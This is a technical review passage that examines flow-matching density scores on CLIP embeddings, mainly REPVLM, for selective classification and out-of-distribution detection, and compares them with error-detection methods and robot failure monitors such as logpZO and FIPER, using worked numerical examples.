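For example, suppose the network returns (0, 2) at the point (0.71, 0.71) in step 4. Subtracting the part that points out of the circle, (1, 1), leaves a projected velocity of (−1, 1). Without the projection, the predicted velocity could carry a particle off the surface.

The label c lets one network represent two densities. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the sphere, so the particles must end up in different places depending on the label. The time and the label rescale and shift the values that pass through each of the six blocks. The network's last layer starts at zero, so before training the velocity is zero everywhere and every embedding gets the score of the uniform density.

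For the main results, Ju and colleagues trained the network on 500,000 image-text pairs for 400,000 steps, in batches of 2,048. This gave 819 million draws, about 1,640 per pair, and each draw used new noise and a new time. A perfect fit to this loss would put all the probability on the proxy embeddings themselves, so a useful score depends on the network spreading some probability to the space between them.

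### Scoring an embedding

To score an embedding z, Ju and colleagues run the flow backwards from z and apply the change-of-variables formula. Because the noise is uniform, p₀ is the same wherever the path ends. It equals one divided by the sphere's surface area A, so the score is

NLL(z) = ln A + ∫₀¹ div v(z_t, t, c) dt

For embeddings of 512 numbers, ln A is about −868 nats. This constant shifts every score equally, so all the differences between scores come from the divergence integral. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, the integral was constant and all the differences came from the starting points.

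An example on a circle shows how the integral separates common inputs from rare ones. Suppose 90% of the data are spread evenly over one tenth of the circle, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the rest. The flow squeezes the uniform noise by a factor of nine in the crowded part, so the integral there is −ln 9, or −2.20. It stretches the noise by a factor of nine elsewhere, so the integral there is +2.20. The circumference is 2π, so the constant is ln 2π, or 1.84. Adding it to the integral gives scores of −0.36 in the crowded part and 4.04 elsewhere.

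The ranking depends only on the integral, so any error in the divergence affects the ranking directly. Calculating the divergence exactly is slow because it is the sum of 512 slopes, and each slope needs a separate gradient calculation at every step along the path.

Ju and colleagues instead use Hutchinson's estimator, a method from 1989 that needs only one gradient calculation per step. Let M be the matrix of all the slopes, where the entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the velocity when the j-th coordinate changes. The divergence is the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. Draw a random vector ε, called a probe, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

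E[εᵀ M ε] = Tr(M)

because the products of different entries of ε average to zero and the squares average to one.

For example, the matrix M with rows (−1, 2) and (2, −3) has trace −4. A probe ε has two entries, each +1 or −1 at random. If the entries have the same sign, εᵀMε is −1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 0. If they have opposite signs, it is −1 − 2 − 2 − 3 = −8. The average equals the trace, but no single probe gives −4. Chen and Lipman warn that the estimator's variance grows with the number of dimensions. That was one reason to keep the divergence out of training, but computing the score still requires estimating the divergence.

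The full calculation starts with the embedding z at time 1 and repeats these steps five times:

1. Draw a probe from a normal distribution and project it onto the tangent space, so that it measures only the spreading along the surface.
2. Evaluate the network's velocity, estimate the divergence with the probe, and add a fifth of the estimate to a running total.
3. Move the point backwards by a fifth of the velocity.
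4. Divide the point by its length to put it back on the sphere.

Adding −868 to the total gives the NLL score. This score is approximate, although Ju and colleagues describe it as an "exact log-density". The formula is exact, but the calculation approximates the integral in five steps. It also uses random probes, so scoring the same embedding twice gives different numbers.

### The cost of a score

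Ju and colleagues measure computation in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations. The CLIP encoder uses 9.25 to embed an image. The five scoring steps add 0.55 (0.11 each), for a total of 9.80. ProbVLM, an earlier add-on that estimates uncertainty for frozen vision-language models, uses 10.35. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the whole encoder ten times with random parts switched off, uses 92.50.

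The figure of 0.11 seems to cover only evaluating the velocity network, not computing the gradient that Hutchinson's estimator also needs. Such a gradient usually takes about as much compute as the evaluation, so the method probably adds closer to 1.1 GFLOPs, or 12% of the encoder's compute instead of 6%. The total would then be about 10.35 GFLOPs, the same as ProbVLM and still far less than running the encoder several times.

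Increasing the number of ODE steps from five to eight did not make the score more useful for selective classification on ImageNet. Acc@90, the accuracy on the 10% of images with the lowest scores, was 69.4% with one step, 72.9% with two, 73.7% with five and 73.5% with eight. Ju and colleagues attribute the success of so few steps to a smooth velocity field and to the return to the sphere after each step.

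### Does the sphere matter?

Ju and colleagues also tested whether the curved geometry helped. They trained two flat versions that used straight lines and projected points onto the sphere only for scoring. One started from normally distributed noise, and the other started from uniform noise on the sphere. All three versions used the same proxy dataset, and the test was again selective classification on ImageNet.

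| Version | Acc@90 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, normal noise | 69.7% | 0.893 |
| Straight lines, uniform noise on the sphere | 71.6% | 0.973 |
| Great-circle arcs, uniform noise on the sphere | 73.3% | 0.993 |

The paper's text gives the spherical version's advantage as "3-5%", but the table shows 1.7 and 3.6 percentage points. Even as relative improvements, they are 2.4% and 5.2%. Both differences are still several times the standard deviation between training runs, which was at most 0.4 points.

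About half of the total gain came from changing the noise and half from following the surface. Normal noise probably does worse partly because its vectors have a typical length of about 23 in 512 dimensions, whereas every embedding has length 1. The flow then has to shrink the vectors as well as arrange their directions, although embeddings differ only in direction. A flat density also has no proper value on the sphere, because the surface has no volume over which to spread the probability. As a flat flow gets closer to putting all its particles on the surface, its density there grows without limit. Its scores therefore partly reflect how tightly the network squeezes the particles onto the surface near each point, which is unrelated to how common the input is.

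## Do high scores go with wrong answers?

Rejecting the images with the highest NLL scores usually raises CLIP's accuracy on the rest, but CLIP still gets many of the lowest-scoring images wrong. Ju and colleagues compared REPVLM with six other uncertainty scores on six image collections, and it came first on four. The near-perfect correlation they report does not mean the score picks out individual errors well.

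### Seven scores on six image collections

The main experiments use ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, and a density fitted to 500,000 pairs of web images and captions from Conceptual Captions. ImageNet has photographs of objects and animals in 1,000 classes, and Food101 has photographs of dishes. The images in CIFAR-100 are only 32 pixels wide. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings, ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other artworks, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings.

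REPVLM's six competitors measure uncertainty in different ways:

- Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the embedding varies across its ten randomised runs of the encoder.
- ProbVLM adds a small network that predicts a spread around each embedding, and applies dropout to that network instead of the encoder.
- Embedding norm is the length of the embedding before scaling, with short embeddings counted as uncertain.
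- Whitened CLIP is the normal-distribution score of Betser and colleagues.
- The Gaussian mixture models the density as a sum of several normal distributions.
- Conformity is the cosine similarity between an embedding and the average embedding of the same kind (image or text). A low similarity means high uncertainty.

The table gives Acc@90, the accuracy after 90% rejection, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

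| Score | ImageNet | Food101 | CIFAR-100 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPVLM | 73.3% | 90.4% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0% | 87.7% | 81.4% | 54.3% | 82.0% | 61.4% |
| ProbVLM | 66.1% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 55.9% | 78.7% | 60.6% |
| Embedding norm | 67.2% | 93.4% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 75.5% | 66.4% |
| Whitened CLIP | 67.4% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 71.4% | 79.2% | 66.1% |
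| Gaussian mixture | 65.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 46.9% |
| Conformity | 70.4% | 91.7% | 80.4% | 69.3% | 78.8% | 67.2% |

REPVLM's largest lead is on ImageNet-R, where it is 6.5 points ahead of dropout. On ImageNet the lead is 2.3 points. Embedding norm, conformity and whitened CLIP all beat REPVLM on Food101 and ImageNet-Sketch, by up to 3.0 points on food and 1.6 on sketches. These gaps are mostly larger than the variation between REPVLM's own runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point. (The Gaussian mixture does so badly on sketches because it ranks them almost in reverse, a failure of density estimation.)

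Ju and colleagues argue that the better a method estimates the density on the sphere, the better it ranks errors. The success of embedding norm on Food101 doesn't fit this claim well, because scaling every embedding to length one removes the norm before REPVLM can use it. Ju and colleagues cite earlier work in which the norm carried information about how common an input was in training. If the norm does carry this information, the scaling discards some of the evidence of familiarity that the density is supposed to provide.

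Results on a larger encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, also complicate the explanation. REPVLM is first or tied for first on all six collections, with 88.5% on ImageNet. But conformity is within one point of it on every collection except ImageNet-Sketch, where REPVLM gets 85.5% and conformity 81.2%. Conformity needs only an average embedding and one dot product, so most of the benefit on this encoder comes from measuring an image's distance from the average. Whitened CLIP, the second-best score on ObjectNet with the small encoder, drops to 53.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, below even the Gaussian mixture.

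REPVLM's results in these tests also don't come from the image's density alone. The formula in the REPVLM paper uses only the embedding's own density, but Nautiyal and colleagues report that the code for selective classification adds a second term, the NLL score of the predicted class's prompt:

score = −ln p(image) − ln p(prompt of the predicted class)

The second term is the same for every image that receives the same label. If the prompt for "ocean liner" is unusual compared with the captions in the proxy dataset, for example, the term raises the uncertainty of every image given that label. This can help if the encoder is often wrong about classes with unusual names, but it can't separate right from wrong answers among images with the same label.

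### What the near-perfect correlation measures

The Spearman correlation is 1.000 whenever accuracy rises at each of the nine steps from 0% to 90% rejected, however small the rises. Each accuracy is an average over many images, so a slight tendency for errors to have higher scores is enough to produce a steady rise.

Suppose a classifier is right on 600 of 1,000 images, and a weak score sorts the images into ten groups of 100. The group with the highest scores contains 45 errors. The following groups contain 44, 43, 42, 41, 39, 38, 37, 36 and 35. Rejecting one group after another changes the accuracy as follows:

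| Images rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the rest | 60.0% | 60.6% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

Accuracy rises from each score group to the next, so the Spearman correlation is 1.000. But the correlation between an image's score group and whether its answer is wrong is only 0.07. The AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 0.54, counting ties as half. Using this score to reject images would therefore work little better than rejecting them at random.

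The same thing happens in the real results. On ImageNet-Sketch, six of the seven methods have a correlation of 1.000, although their Acc@90 ranges from 60.6% to 67.2%. On ImageNet, dropout has a higher correlation than REPVLM (0.995 against 0.988), even though dropout's Acc@90 is lower. One small dip in REPVLM's curve lowers its correlation but matters little to a user.

The Acc@90 results are less encouraging. After REPVLM rejects 90% of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, the encoder still misclassifies about 1,335 of the remaining 5,000. The results table in the REPVLM paper doesn't include the accuracy before rejection, but it is probably around 65%, since the weakest scores, ProbVLM and the Gaussian mixture, have correlations below 0.5 on ImageNet and reach only about 66% after rejection. If so, REPVLM gains about eight points by rejecting nine images out of ten.

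A rough calculation converts this gain into an AUROC for errors. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73.3% at 90% rejection corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. Starting accuracies between 62% and 66% give values from 0.55 to 0.58. The estimate depends on one end of the rejection curve and could be off if the scores are distributed differently, but it is far below 1, the value for a perfect predictor of errors.

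### The missing comparison

The obvious alternative to the negative log-likelihood score is the probability that the model gives to its own top class, which needs no extra training and almost no computation. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) and *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) both report an AUROC of 0.81 for using this probability to detect the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet.

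The bell-curve calculation, run in reverse, converts an AUROC of 0.81 and the 62% starting accuracy in Lafon and colleagues' test to an Acc@90 of about 95%. The encoder in that test has the same architecture as the one in the REPVLM experiments but was trained on different data, so the comparison with 73.3% is not exact. Still, that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

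Ju and colleagues left out methods that measure only ambiguity because these do not measure the model's ignorance. Nautiyal and colleagues left out methods that need no training because they wanted to compare probabilistic models trained on embeddings. Those choices are sensible for a study of ignorance, but selective classification counts every error regardless of its cause, and a user who wants fewer errors would first look at the top-class probability. The results show that REPVLM beats several more complicated scores, but not that it is a good way to find mistakes.

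### Familiar images, wrong answers

Density can reveal an error only if the error comes from unfamiliarity. Many errors on ImageNet have another cause. Lafon and colleagues show a photograph of a container ship that CLIP labels an ocean liner, and one of an Eskimo dog that it labels a Siberian husky. The web has plenty of pictures of large ships and sled dogs, so these images could easily lie in dense regions and get low scores. The encoder was trained on many similar images but doesn't place the two classes in each pair far enough apart.

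If the only prompts are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship", CLIP will probably classify the sled dog correctly, but if the prompts name the two breeds, it gets the same photograph wrong. The photograph's embedding and density are the same in both cases, so density can't show whether the listed classes are easy or hard to tell apart. REPVLM's second term changes with the predicted label, but it measures how common the label's prompt is, not how well the prompt matches the image.

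An experiment by Lafon and colleagues shows that how well an image embedding predicts CLIP's errors depends on the classes. They trained a network to predict from the image embedding alone whether CLIP's answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.964, compared with 0.899 for the top-class probability. On ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are closely related, its AUROC was only 0.787, lower than that of the top-class probability. Adding the text embedding of the predicted class raised the ImageNet figure to 0.888. Unlike a density model, the network was trained on labelled errors, and it still needed the predicted class to detect errors well on ImageNet.

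GeoFlowVLM addresses part of this problem by learning how images and texts occur together. It replaces REPVLM's second term with one that depends on the image:

score = −ln p(image) − ln p(prompt of the predicted class | image)

The new term is high if the proxy dataset rarely pairs such images with such texts, so a familiar photograph can get a high score if its label fits poorly. In tests by Nautiyal and colleagues with a still larger CLIP encoder, adding the term raised Acc@90 on ImageNet from 82.3% to 83.9%. Across five image collections and two encoders, the improvement over REPVLM ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 points. The gains are consistent but small, perhaps because captions often just call both kinds of vessel a ship.

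High scores can also go with right answers. Lin and colleagues report that their own density-based method rated an unusual photograph of a wooden spoon as highly uncertain, even though CLIP had classified it correctly. Rejecting such an image lowers accuracy on the remaining images. *FailSAE*, a 2026 paper on predicting CLIP's failures, describes a small network that sorts CLIP's answers into four groups rather than putting all errors on one scale. The groups are correct answers, errors on familiar kinds of images, errors on unfamiliar kinds, and errors caused by deliberate manipulation of the image. The network has to learn these groups from labelled examples.

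### Methods that target errors directly

Lin and colleagues also use densities, but they fit a separate one to each class. They compress the image embeddings to 128 numbers and describe each class by a normal distribution fitted to labelled images. For a new image, they divide its density under the predicted class by the sum of its densities under all classes. The result s is close to 1 if the predicted class fits much better than the others. They average it with the top-class probability p_max:

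uncertainty = 1 − (p_max + s) / 2

The division makes s almost the opposite of the NLL score. Suppose there are only two equally common classes, container ship and ocean liner. A typical photograph of a ship has densities of 8 and 6 under the two classes, and an odd photograph has densities of 0.08 and 0.0008. For the typical photograph, s is 8/14, or 57%, so the method treats the answer as doubtful. For the odd one, s is 99%. The overall densities are 7 and 0.04, which give NLL scores of −1.95 and 3.21, so the NLL score would reject the odd photograph first. The scores differ because the division cancels out how common an image is overall, which is all that the image term of the NLL score measures.

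On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, the class-wise method reached an AUROC of 0.875 for detecting errors. It did nearly as well without the top-class probability, so the NLL score is weak at this task because its density ignores the classes, not because it uses a density. Lin and colleagues say that their method mainly seems to detect ambiguous or noisy images, with only some signs that it detects unfamiliar ones.

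ViLU, the method of Lafon and colleagues, trains a small network to predict the probability that CLIP's answer is wrong. The network receives the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class, and an average of the text embeddings of all candidate classes. The average is weighted according to the image, so the network can take close alternatives into account. Training uses images for which CLIP's answer is known to be right or wrong, and gives wrong answers extra weight when they are rare. ViLU reached 0.895 on ImageNet and averaged 0.932 over 13 image collections, against 0.818 for the top-class probability.

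Another option is to estimate how uncertain the encoder's parameters are, which is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty behind REPVLM. BayesVLM (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*) does this for the encoder's last layers and uses the result to calculate how uncertain each cosine similarity is. It detects ImageNet errors slightly better than the top-class probability in tests by Lafon and colleagues, and slightly worse in tests by Lin and colleagues. Even this more direct estimate of the model's ignorance thus adds little here, which suggests that ignorance does not explain most of these errors.

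The methods differ greatly in the data they need:

| Method | What it needs besides the encoder's outputs | AUROC for errors on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | Nothing | 0.81 |
| REPVLM | Image-text pairs, without class labels | About 0.56 (estimated above) |
| BayesVLM | Access to the encoder's last layers and training objective | 0.79 and 0.82 |
| Class-wise densities | Labelled images of every class | 0.875 |
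| ViLU | Labelled images, to check which answers are wrong | 0.895 |

REPVLM's data are the easiest to collect. A density fitted to 50,000 pairs gave almost the same Acc@90 on ImageNet as one fitted to 500,000, and the same density works for any list of classes. The class-wise method can beat its competitors with ten labelled images per class, but that is still 10,000 images for ImageNet, and they should resemble the images the model will be used on. ViLU needs about 2.5% of the ImageNet data to beat the top-class probability.

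The advantage of labelled data shrinks when the test images change. Lin and colleagues fitted their class densities to ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-A, the set of hard photographs. The densities' AUROC fell to 0.70 at best, compared with 0.76 for the top-class probability.

Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images, similar to the data REPVLM uses, without any labelled images from the test collections. When catching 95% of wrong answers, ViLU mistakenly flagged an average of 68.6% of right ones across 12 collections, compared with 70.5% for the top-class probability. ViLU did worse than the top-class probability on four of the 12, including Food101 and a collection of car models, although Lafon and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

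## Does the score pick out unfamiliar inputs?

Images from an unfamiliar source usually get higher NLL scores than familiar ones, but the scores of the two groups overlap. In the largest test on vision-language models, a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the unfamiliar images usually flagged most of the familiar ones too. Related scores can detect that a robot is about to fail, but they also flag harmless changes in its surroundings.

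### Web images against other collections

Ju and colleagues treat ImageNet photographs as familiar and test whether REPVLM gives higher scores to images from two other collections. ImageNet-R is a mild shift because its artworks show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. EuroSAT, which contains satellite photographs, is a large shift. The score is the image's NLL, without the prompt term that REPVLM adds for selective classification. They plot the results as curves and describe the detection as robust.

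The test uses ImageNet as the familiar set, but the density was fitted to web images, so neither the familiar nor the unfamiliar set was used to fit it. The test therefore shows that artworks and satellite photographs lie further from the web images than ImageNet photographs do, but not that any of them stand out from the web images themselves.

Nautiyal and colleagues tested that directly. They fitted the densities to 990,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions and used 10,000 other images from the same collection as the familiar set. The unfamiliar sets were 10,000 images from each of five collections, including ImageNet. These are REPVLM's results:

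| Unfamiliar images | AUROC with CLIP | FPR95 with CLIP | AUROC with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.722 | 88% | 0.741 |
| Food101 | 0.793 | 98% | 0.753 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.835 | 75% or more | 0.790 |
| ObjectNet | 0.873 | 90% | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.7% | 0.798 |

Suppose a photo service receives 10,000 familiar images and 100 images like those in ObjectNet. A threshold that catches 95 of the 100 also flags about 8,980 of the familiar ones. Only about 1% of the flagged images are unfamiliar, and a person would have to check about 90% of all the images. The AUROC of 0.873 looks much better because it averages over all thresholds. Many ObjectNet images have high scores, so a user who can accept missing more of them could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms.

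The result for Food101 is worse than guessing at this threshold. Flagging 95% of all images at random would flag 95% of both the food photographs and the familiar images, so guessing has an FPR95 of 95%. REPVLM's is 98%, even though a food photograph scores higher than a web image in 79% of pairs. Both figures can be true because about one food photograph in twenty scores lower than 98% of the web images, so an unfamiliar source can contain images with a higher estimated density than nearly all the familiar ones.

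CIFAR-100 is the one clear success, but that may have more to do with blur than with what the images show. The images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them for the encoder makes them blurry. Nautiyal and colleagues removed all images less than 224 pixels wide or high from the training data. Ju and colleagues also found heavily blurred pictures among the highest-scoring images in web data. The success also depends on the encoder, since REPVLM's FPR95 on the same CIFAR-100 images rises to 93% with SigLIP.

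A density that fits the data better doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar images better. With CLIP, GeoFlowVLM's image density has an average negative log-likelihood of −4.01 nats per dimension on held-out web images, compared with −3.49 for REPVLM, so it fits better by about 530 nats per image. Yet its AUROC is lower than REPVLM's on four of the five collections, including ImageNet, where it is 0.704. Nautiyal and colleagues explain that detection depends on the contrast between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar images, not on their level. If a better fit lowers every image's score by 530 nats, the ranking stays the same. ProbVLM had the lowest AUROC on every collection with both encoders.

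### Diffusion densities for other encoders

There is a theoretical case for using density to detect unfamiliar inputs. The best possible score is the density of unfamiliar inputs at a point divided by the density of familiar ones, because no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the NLL score ranks inputs equally well if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. The numerator is then constant, so the ratio rises as the familiar density falls, just as the NLL score does.

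Real unfamiliar inputs are rarely spread evenly. Suppose the density of unfamiliar inputs is 8 at point A and 0.1 at point B, while the density of familiar inputs is 2 at A and 0.5 at B. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is 4 at A and 0.2 at B, so an input at A is much more likely to be unfamiliar than one at B. But the NLL score is higher at B, because the familiar density is lower there.

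Järve and colleagues tested the idea on versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used the activations just before the last layer as embeddings and fitted a diffusion model to them. A trained diffusion model can be converted into an ODE that carries data to noise, so the change-of-variables formula gives a density, as it does for flow matching.

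The next table compares this density with two simpler methods. One scores an input by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training embeddings, and the other fits a single normal distribution. Each cell gives the AUROC first for unfamiliar collections that resemble the familiar one, then for those that differ more.

| Familiar images | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | Normal distribution |
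|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.67 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.77 |

On the two CIFAR collections, the diffusion density is far better than the normal distribution and close to nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, it performs close to chance for the similar collections. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. The embeddings can't be the main problem, because both simpler methods did better with the same embeddings.

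The diffusion model had also learned useful information that its density did not capture. Järve and colleagues derived another score from how well the model predicts added noise when given each of the classifier's five most likely classes as the image's label. This score reached 0.81 and 0.86 on ImageNet but, unlike the plain density, it needs class labels.

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fitted diffusion densities to embeddings from three encoders to find out which kinds of change each one misses. The encoders were CLIP, ResNet-50 and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. CIFAR-10 was the familiar set. The unfamiliar sets included photographs of house numbers, the other object classes in CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Each table cell gives the AUROC of the density, followed by the AUROC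 of the distance to the nearest neighbours in the same embeddings.

| Encoder | House numbers | Other objects | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.92 |
| DINOv2 | 0.87, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.57, 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.94 |

The DINOv2 density detects new kinds of objects but is close to chance on corrupted images. The ResNet-50 density has the opposite pattern. The CLIP density is best on house numbers and weakest on other objects. All three densities separate textures and faces from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

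False alarms were also much rarer in some of these tests than in Nautiyal and colleagues' tests. With CLIP, catching 95% of the house numbers meant wrongly flagging 14% of the familiar images. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of objects, so most other images stand out. Fewer images look unusual beside a large web collection, which contains pictures of almost everything.

Bhuyan found a way to predict the score's weakness on corrupted images without using any unfamiliar collection. Blurring the familiar images and adding noise lowered their average log-density by 4,171 with ResNet-50, 282 with CLIP and 81 with DINOv2. Ranking six densities, two per encoder, by the size of this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on the corrupted images.

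Bhuyan combined the encoders to cover all three kinds of change. The method converts each encoder's score into the share of familiar images with a score at least as extreme, then uses the smallest share, so an extreme score from one encoder is enough to flag an image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the combined score reached at least 0.94 on all three unfamiliar sets in the table. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it reached only 0.81 on house numbers, while CLIP's density alone reached 0.90. Each added encoder increases the chance of flagging an unfamiliar image, but also of flagging a familiar one by mistake.

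Nearest neighbours beat the density in seven of the nine comparisons in the table. On corrupted images, the gap is largest for DINOv2, with an AUROC of 0.87 for neighbours and 0.57 for the density. Corruption must therefore still change DINOv2's embeddings, even though the density hardly changes. Nearest neighbours need no training either, but they require keeping the familiar embeddings for comparison.

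### Alarms for robots and other systems

Other fields use likelihood thresholds to catch particular problems. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses one to flag queries meant to copy a network-intrusion detector, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. *PCNET* (2026) scores a language model's internal states by NLL to find hallucinations, false statements that the model presents as fact. Its density comes from a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products designed to make probabilities easy to calculate. PCNET also includes a contrastive term, so its performance can't be credited to density alone. In both cases the threshold helps only if the problem comes with unusual inputs or internal states, so an attacker whose queries look like ordinary traffic could get past FlowGuard.

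Robots provide a more direct test because each run ends in success or failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. Failures are hard to collect in advance because there are so many kinds. A robot putting a square on a peg may never pick it up, drop it early or late, or leave it tilted. The paper's system, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs and treats unfamiliar situations as signs of failure.

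Their best score, logpZO, uses flow matching in the following way:

1. Convert the latest camera images into embeddings and combine them with measurements of the robot's position. This gives an observation vector.
2. Train a flow that connects observations from successful runs with normally distributed noise.
3. During a new run, follow the flow from the current observation to a noise vector Z.
4. Use the squared length ‖Z‖² as the score.

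If the observation is familiar, Z should look like standard normal noise. In 100 dimensions, for example, the squared length of such noise averages 100 and usually stays within about 30 of that. A squared length of 300 would mean that the flow has mapped the observation to a region where noise almost never falls.

#### Setting the threshold

The score needs a threshold, and a fixed one works poorly if the normal score changes during the task. Suppose the score is usually 20 while the robot is reaching for an object and 60 while grasping it. A fixed threshold has to be above 60 to avoid constant false alarms, so it would miss a suspicious score of 40 during the reach.

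Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. They record the scores of a separate set of successful runs. For each moment in the task, they set the threshold at the average score plus a margin. The margins are wide enough that a new successful run has at most a chosen chance, such as 5%, of crossing the threshold at any time during the task.

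Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on false alarms but does not guarantee that any failures are caught. A score that never changed would satisfy the guarantee and catch nothing. FPR95 instead fixes the share of unfamiliar inputs caught and measures the resulting false alarms. The conformal guarantee also requires the new runs to come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold.

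#### What the alarms caught

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, with about 2,000 test runs per task. Some runs had normal conditions, and in others the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through. Two accuracy measures for each task and condition gave 16 comparisons. The logpZO score ranked first in nine or ten of them (the paper gives both counts) and in the top three in 11.

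Random network distillation had the second-highest overall accuracy. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, random network on familiar observations, and a poor copy signals an unfamiliar observation. The method ranked in the top three in ten comparisons but first in only two.

On a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons, with only 50 test runs per task. Balanced accuracy for the best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose one score before knowing which works best in a given setting.

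Some alarms coincided with visible mistakes. The logpZO score jumped when the gripper lost hold of the square and when a hammer slipped as one arm passed it to the other. The score takes about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 possible action plans and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. STAC also usually detected failures only after a successful run would have ended.

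Unfamiliar conditions also caused false alarms on the real robot. In one test the towel started out crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. In another the towel was green, though the robot had trained only with white and grey ones. When Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using only normal conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and could perhaps count as failures. Setting new thresholds with successful runs from the changed conditions helped, but that requires knowing about the change in advance.

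#### Unfamiliar but harmless

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that a score based only on observations reacts to any new situation, including ones the robot can handle, and can miss warning signs in the robot's planned actions. Their system, FIPER, raises an alarm only if two scores are high over a short period. The first applies random network distillation to the observations. The second samples many action plans for the same observation and measures how scattered they are.

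FIPER uses entropy rather than variance to measure the scatter because a robot may have several good options. If it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its sampled plans fall into two tight groups. The variance is large because the groups are far apart, but the entropy is low because each plan clearly belongs to one group. If the robot has no clear plan, the samples spread out between the groups and the entropy rises.

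In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the existing methods that Römer and colleagues tested. Requiring two signals reduces false alarms, but FIPER misses a failure if only one of them appears.

In the 2026 comparison described earlier, logpZO did worse than disagreement among models, mainly because of false alarms. This also suggests that unfamiliar observations are too broad a warning sign.

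### Two flow scores with no part in common

The results for logpZO are weak evidence about REPVLM. Both methods use flow matching, but they score inputs with different terms of the change-of-variables formula. That formula combines a base term, the log-density ln p₀(x₀) of the noise point x₀ that belongs to x, with a divergence term. logpZO uses only the base term, which for normally distributed noise is a constant minus half the squared length of x₀. REPVLM's ranking depends only on the divergence term, because its noise is uniform and the base term is therefore constant. On REPVLM's sphere, logpZO would give every input the same score, because every noise vector has length 1.

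A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose half the data follow a normal distribution around −1 and half a normal distribution around +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost no data lie near 0. In one dimension, a flow can't change the order of the points, so the point with half the data on each side must come from the middle of the noise. A perfectly trained flow would give these values:

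| | x = 0, in the empty middle | x = 1, in the centre of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Noise point x₀ | 0 | 0.67 |
| Squared length (logpZO) | 0 | 0.45 |
| −ln p₀(x₀) | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Divergence integral | 47.70 | −1.84 |
| NLL score | 48.62 | −0.69 |

The full NLL score correctly shows that x = 0 is extremely improbable, but logpZO gives this point the lowest possible score, treating it as the most familiar input possible. This happens because logpZO omits the divergence term, which is the only part of the score that reflects the empty middle, where the flow has to stretch the centre of the noise across the gap.

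Even so, dropping the divergence can help in practice. Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to beat the full density because the divergence is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and they included the full density among the nine scores they compared. An imperfect flow may also map an unfamiliar observation to an unusual noise point because it was not trained on such observations. In that case logpZO detects an error in the flow, which the perfectly trained flow in the example would not make.

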